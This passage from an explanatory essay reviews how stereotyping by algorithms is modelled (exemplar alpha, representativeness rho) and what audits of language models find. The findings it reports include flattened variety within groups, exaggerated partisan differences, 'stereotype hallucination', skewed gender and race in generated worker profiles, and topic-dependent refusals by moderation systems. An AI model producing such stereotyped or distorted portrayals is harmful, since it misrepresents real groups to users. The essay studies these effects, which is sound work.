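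Mitigation also removed the effect on the Rand index and on balance. It changes the points themselves, whereas fair clustering keeps the points and changes how they are grouped. Mitigation looks better in this experiment because the original data consisted of two mixed clouds. If the recorded positions had been accurate, the low clustering cost after mitigation would have been misleading, because it would have been based on distances between false positions created by mitigation.

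### What the synthetic design can establish

Every result in these experiments is a decision, a score or a grouping. The results support one part of Crawford's view that representation underlies allocation, since distorting the records changes what an algorithm does. In two of the experiments, the distortion also affects something people want, an interview or a higher value of y, which the researchers assume is desirable. None of the experiments measures the harm of being stereotyped, which Abbasi and colleagues believe exists whatever the algorithm does.

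The mitigation tests are weaker, because the researchers distorted the data with the same models that the mitigation inverts. People who work on inverse problems, such as inferring an object's shape from the waves it reflects, call this an "inverse crime". Wirgin (*The inverse crime*, 2004) takes the phrase from a textbook that warns against the practice because it makes success trivial, but he defends it as a way to find out whether a problem has more than one solution. In one example, a single measurement of reflected light is compatible with infinitely many positions of a mirror, and a second measurement at another frequency can determine which is correct.

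The researchers knew the true exemplar and alpha in the 2019 experiments, so they could also have reported how often the method found them. This would have been a useful test because many combinations of exemplar and alpha can explain the same records. They instead reported averages, counts and clustering scores, which can look right when the underlying estimate is wrong.

The artificial populations also suit the method. In the regression and clustering tests, both social groups come from the same distributions, so We're All Equal (WAE) is true by construction. The choice of exemplar helps too, because the method detects stereotyping from a shift in the group's mean and tends to pick extreme members. In the regression test, the exemplar was the most extreme person available. In the clustering test, the group's mean lies between the clouds, where there is almost nobody, so nearly any exemplar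 would shift it noticeably. The interview test suits the method less because its groups differ. A lambda of 1.5 satisfies the paper's version of WAE only if the tolerance is at least 0.5, and Abbasi and colleagues don't report the tolerance they used.

In the 2019 experiments, the correction always matched the distortion, so the results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions may not hold in real data, and later work on other corrections gives some reason for caution. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took real student records with little difference between the sexes, added known biases, and compared eight corrections against the original records. One correction, which reverses uncertain decisions to bring the two groups' success rates together, was among the best when the added bias consisted of unfairly low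 marks for one group. When the bias came from a skewed selection of students, it introduced unfairness against the privileged group.

Biases that people produce themselves are even messier. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) asked participants to predict students' exam results from short descriptions, expecting stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature to lower the predictions for boys. They treated the real exam results as the fair answers. Their fuller account, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), reports that some bias corrections that do well in the usual tests do not do well when compared with the real results.

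Adriaensen and colleagues tested their own method on synthetic data and on the participants' predictions. On the synthetic data, it came close to a model trained on unbiased data when given the correct bias probability. On the participants' predictions, it beat the other corrections but fell further short of that model, which they attribute to other biases that their method didn't account for. They also found that small errors in the assumed strength of the bias did little harm to the results on synthetic data. This is mildly encouraging for the 2019 method, though its estimate of alpha can be far off if the tolerance is wrong.

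Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that, besides using a single exemplar and a single alpha, they left out other psychological models of stereotypes. One treats a stereotype as a network of linked attributes, and another treats it as a general belief about a group that isn't based on any particular member.

Using a single alpha for the whole group can distort individual scores. In the earlier group of three, the true scores were 2, 4 and 9, and the last person was the exemplar. Suppose the person who scored 2 is not stereotyped, while an alpha of 0.8 raises the score of 4 to 8, so the records are 2, 8 and 9. If the majority's mean is 5 and the tolerance is 0, the method picks the right exemplar, estimates an alpha of about 0.33 for the whole group, and returns scores of −1.5, 7.5 and 9. The group's mean is right again, but the person whose record was correct now has a negative score.

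## What later studies of people and generative models show

The 2019 experiments fed invented records into algorithms, so no person saw a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed machine errors to people and measured their reactions. One of the four researchers, Solon Barocas, had helped develop Crawford's distinction. The team studied object recognition, which lets a phone find every photo with an oven in it, and focused on false positives, where the software reports an object that isn't there.

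### Which errors people mind

The researchers first asked 80 online participants which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or with men. For 13 objects, more than half of the participants asked about the object linked it to one gender, such as handbags with women and trucks with men. Nobody linked 18 of the objects to either gender, including the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to see keyboards in photos of men as a stereotype.

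In the next experiment, 600 people looked at a mock page of search results with eight photos. Some saw a search for "oven" that had wrongly returned three photos of women, and others saw one that had wrongly returned three photos of men. A third group saw the same photos of women in results for "bowl", which has no link to gender. (The five correct photos all contained both an oven and a bowl.) A parallel version used hair dryers and toothbrushes. Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, how competent women are and how they felt about women, and wrote labels for new pictures. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the conditions. But participants saw only one page of results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects are too slow and diffuse for a survey to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of years of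 exposure, which worried Crawford.

People did object to the errors when asked. In one study, 100 participants rated how personally harmful different errors were to them, from 0 to 9. In another, which used a larger set of objects, 300 participants rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them. Half of the participants in each study were women. The table shows how much worse they rated errors that reinforced a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected with a woman) than neutral errors or errors that violated a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected with a man).

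| Difference in rating, in points | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing vs. neutral, 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing vs. violating, 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing vs. neutral, 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcing vs. violating, 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The negative number in the last row means that men minded the violating errors more. This is due to things people wear, such as lipstick and football helmets, which made up 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects in the larger study. For the other 27, men rated the two kinds of error about equally, and women rated the reinforcing kind half a point worse. For wearable objects, the regression coefficients imply that both men and women rated violating errors worse than reinforcing ones, men by almost a full point and women by about 0.2 points.

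Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the discomfort at seeing lipstick attributed to a man comes from anxiety about masculinity or hostility toward transgender people. They argue that designers should give such reactions less weight, and admit that this qualifies their view that researchers should believe people who report harm. Participants also knew that the question was about harm, so their ratings may partly reflect what they thought they should object to.

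Alpha can't capture these differences. Suppose a table records which objects appear in which photos. Adding a false oven to three photos of women changes the table as much as adding a false bowl to the same photos, so any measure of distance between the true and recorded tables gives both errors the same score. The women in the smaller study rated errors like the false oven a full point worse, while the men rated both kinds about the same. One could multiply the distortion by a weight for each object and each audience. Wang and colleagues consider a similar approach as a starting point, with a different penalty for each type of error. The lipstick case shows that surveys alone can't supply the weights, because someone has to decide whose discomfort should count.

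### Fitting the two models to generated content

When a chatbot is asked for a biography of a nurse, it makes one up, so there is no true record for alpha or rho to distort. A researcher can still generate thousands of these biographies and compare the invented nurses with statistics about real ones.

This comparison can avoid the WAE assumption that Abbasi and colleagues needed, because censuses and surveys often give the real frequency of a trait in two groups. The researcher still has to decide whether the real frequency is the right standard. If a labor market is unequal, a chatbot that matched its job statistics perfectly would present that inequality as normal.

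The exemplar model multiplies a group's variance by (1 − alpha)². If V stands for variance, loss of variety in generated content would therefore give

alpha = 1 − √(V among generated members / V among real members)

If a group's generated members have a quarter of the variance of its real members, its alpha is 0.5. But chatbots tend to repeat themselves on any subject, so this is evidence of stereotyping of a particular group only if that group loses more variety than others do.

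Rho would measure how far a model overstates a distinctive trait. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of a group and 40% of everyone else have some trait, and that a model gives it to 88% of the group members it makes up. The log-odds of these shares are 0.405, −0.405 and 1.992. Solving the log-odds version of the representativeness formula for rho gives

rho = (1.992 − 0.405) / (0.405 + 0.405) ≈ 2

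### Less variety within groups

Early evidence of lost variety came from research on whether chatbots could replace survey participants. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with real people and found the models' answers less varied on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question with five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the options.

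*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares the loss between groups, which is closer to what alpha would require. Five models wrote self-descriptions in the voices of people from different groups. The descriptions by nonbinary characters varied much less in meaning and contained more words that set the group apart. Those by male characters were among the most varied. Descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters were also more uniform than those by characters from other ethnic groups. The scores were rescaled within each model to rank the groups, so they cannot be converted into an alpha. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a similar 2024 result in which models portrayed subordinate racial groups as more homogeneous than dominant ones.

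Generative models also understate the variety of people within an occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium produce over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Here the group is an occupation and the traits are gender and race. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. The researchers also calculated gender entropy, which is 0 when all workers have the same gender and 1 when two genders are evenly split. It averaged 0.66 in the real workforce, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral.

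On average, the racial variety in Gemini's output was close to the real level, but 99.9% of the housekeepers it generated were Hispanic. Across the four models, the share of Hispanic housekeepers was about 48 percentage points too high. An average over occupations can therefore hide an extreme stereotype about one of them, as could a single alpha for a whole model.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

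The study closest to an estimate of rho concerns American politics. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on issues such as health insurance. They compared the answers with the positions that Democrats and Republicans gave for themselves in a national election survey. To measure exaggeration, they used an equation from Bordalo and colleagues:

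guess for Republicans = (1 + gamma) × real Republican average − gamma × real Democratic average

This has the same form as the log-odds equation for representativeness, with gamma in place of rho and average answers in place of log-odds. The survey's human participants had also guessed the parties' positions, and their gamma was 0.44. The models' gammas ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If Republicans really averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, people would place the Republicans at about 5.9, and GPT-4, with a gamma of 0.89, would place them at about 6.8.

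Jeoung and colleagues used only ten of the survey's questions, and gamma varied a lot between them, with a standard deviation of 1.16 for people and 0.71 for GPT-4. A second test, on moral values, gave lower figures for five of the six models, and a negative one for the small model Llama 3 8B. The models are also old now. The results are fairly convincing about the general direction, but not about how individual models rank. The researchers also tried adding a short explanation of the bias to the prompt. On the political questions, this cut a separate index of exaggeration from 115 to 27 for GPT-4 but raised it from 11 to 17 for Llama 3 8B.

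*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found larger distortions in simulated survey answers from several models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. The paper calls the simulated population a caricature and the opposite of flattening, by which it means blurring the differences between groups. The 2024 survey study used "flatten" to mean losing variety within a group, so the two findings are compatible.

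The percentages alone can't show whether the distortion resembles alpha or rho. A model could raise the explained share from 10% to 65% by placing the political groups' average opinions about four times as far apart as they really are. It could also do so by leaving the averages alone and moving everyone about three quarters of the way toward their own group's average, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.76. To tell which happened, researchers would have to report the averages and the spread within each group separately.

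Some distortions fit neither model. Rho can only exaggerate a real difference, but van der Linden and colleagues found that models reversed the majority gender in 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation. In 20 of those, the models made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women make up 23% of American chefs but between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models generated. A positive rho would have pushed the share below 23%, since women are less common among chefs than among workers in general. The researchers think developers may have overcorrected when trying to increase diversity. Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations, and their average share was 9 percentage points below the real one, which Crawford would probably call erasure rather than stereotyping.

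Models can also invent differences between groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what they saw. Other participants guessed what members of certain groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or city and country people, would see. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. The researchers measured how different two groups' answers were by having a language model guess the group from the words alone, so 50% accuracy meant no detectable difference.

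For politics, accuracy was 49% on what people really saw, 65% on people's guesses about each party, and 90% on GPT-4o mini's guesses. People's guesses moderately exaggerated real tendencies. The models' guesses didn't match the real differences even in content, and training the models on the participants' answers didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". When Llama did the grading, it still scored 84% on GPT-4o mini's guesses and only 57% on the human ones, so the gap arises not only because GPT-4o mini easily recognizes its own stereotypes.

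Rho doesn't describe this well. A huge rho could exaggerate a tiny real difference, but it could not change what the difference is about. The exemplar model does somewhat better because its exemplar can be any point in the feature space, including a made-up Republican who resembles no real one.

### More women, described differently

Generated text can include more women without portraying them less stereotypically. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender. On average the models produced more women than men, even in many occupations where most real workers are men. The exceptions were manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. Nonbinary people never appeared in the output of GPT-3.5 or Llama. *More Women,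 Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports the same tilt toward women in ten models, which typically made 65% to over 80% of the characters in their stories female.

Mickel and colleagues then looked for words that were significantly more common in the women's texts or in the men's, and compared them with the words that set women and men apart when the prompt named a gender. In all three models, the women who appeared unprompted resembled the requested women more than the unprompted men did. Words about care, empathy and appearance went mostly with women. Yoga was distinctive only for women, and other sports only for men. The exception was family words, which were more typical of men. The first version of the paper sorted the words into categories by hand, but Mickel and colleagues later grouped them automatically and again found "compassionate" and "empathetic" on the women's side.

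The gap in wording was larger on average in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini also wrote about more women, so an audit that only counted women would have recorded progress, even though there were more texts in which the stereotyped descriptions could occur.

A researcher applying rho would get different answers depending on the trait chosen. Rho might show no exaggeration, or even a reversal, in the share of women among generated doctors, but a lot of exaggeration in the share of women described as empathetic. The second calculation would require knowing how often biographies of real women and men use such words. Mickel and colleagues compared generated women only with generated men, so they show that the models describe the two differently, but not that the models exaggerate the difference.

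*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026. In its tests, the models attributed stereotyped phrases to a woman or a man and judged moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Gender bias was common in these newer models but differed considerably between them, so figures for GPT-4o-mini may not apply to current systems.

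### Friedler's audits of moderation

In their own work on generative AI, Friedler and her colleagues have studied what the systems refuse to say or flag as unacceptable. This is a different harm from stereotyping because it affects whose speech is allowed rather than how a group is portrayed. The most recent of these studies is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), by Dai, Lurie, Danaé Metaxa and Friedler.

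They built AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. Its 3,121 texts come from Wikipedia and cover 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each text, and also submits it to OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags objectionable content. DeepSeek gets the texts in both English and Chinese. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is probably due to the topic rather than to insults or crude language.

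Refusals were rare, at 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, but they clustered by topic and changed over time. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's systems, often refused topics sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. Other changes were unannounced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the drugs. Dai and colleagues treat such coincidences as leads to investigate, since the audit can't show why a company's system changed.

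Two earlier audits tested moderation at a single point in time. One, presented at FAccT in 2024, tested ChatGPT's guardrails with television scripts and, according to Dai and colleagues, found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged more television violence than the shows' age ratings would justify. The other, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025), found that moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag identity-related text.

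Alpha and rho would not measure any of this, because a blocked text leaves no description to analyze. The two harms could still interact. If a filter removed the more unusual accounts of life in some group, an auditor who saw only the remaining ones would find less variety than the group had supplied. The moderation audits don't test whether this happens.

### Influence and resemblance

Much of this research resembles the 2019 paper but does not draw on it. Jeoung and colleagues take representativeness directly from Bordalo and colleagues and do not cite Abbasi and colleagues. They use "exemplar" for a group's most distinctive attribute, whereas the 2019 paper uses it for a member of the group. Van der Linden and colleagues measure both lost variety and exaggeration, but they build on earlier audits of image search and do not cite the 2019 paper either.

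Wang and colleagues cite it but use none of its measures. They list it among works that invoke stereotypes to explain why some errors are worse than others, then object that researchers have done little to establish how stereotypes actually affect people.

No published study seems to estimate alpha or rho for a generative model, though one could easily have been overlooked. Political surveys would be a natural place to start because they already record the answers of real people in both groups.
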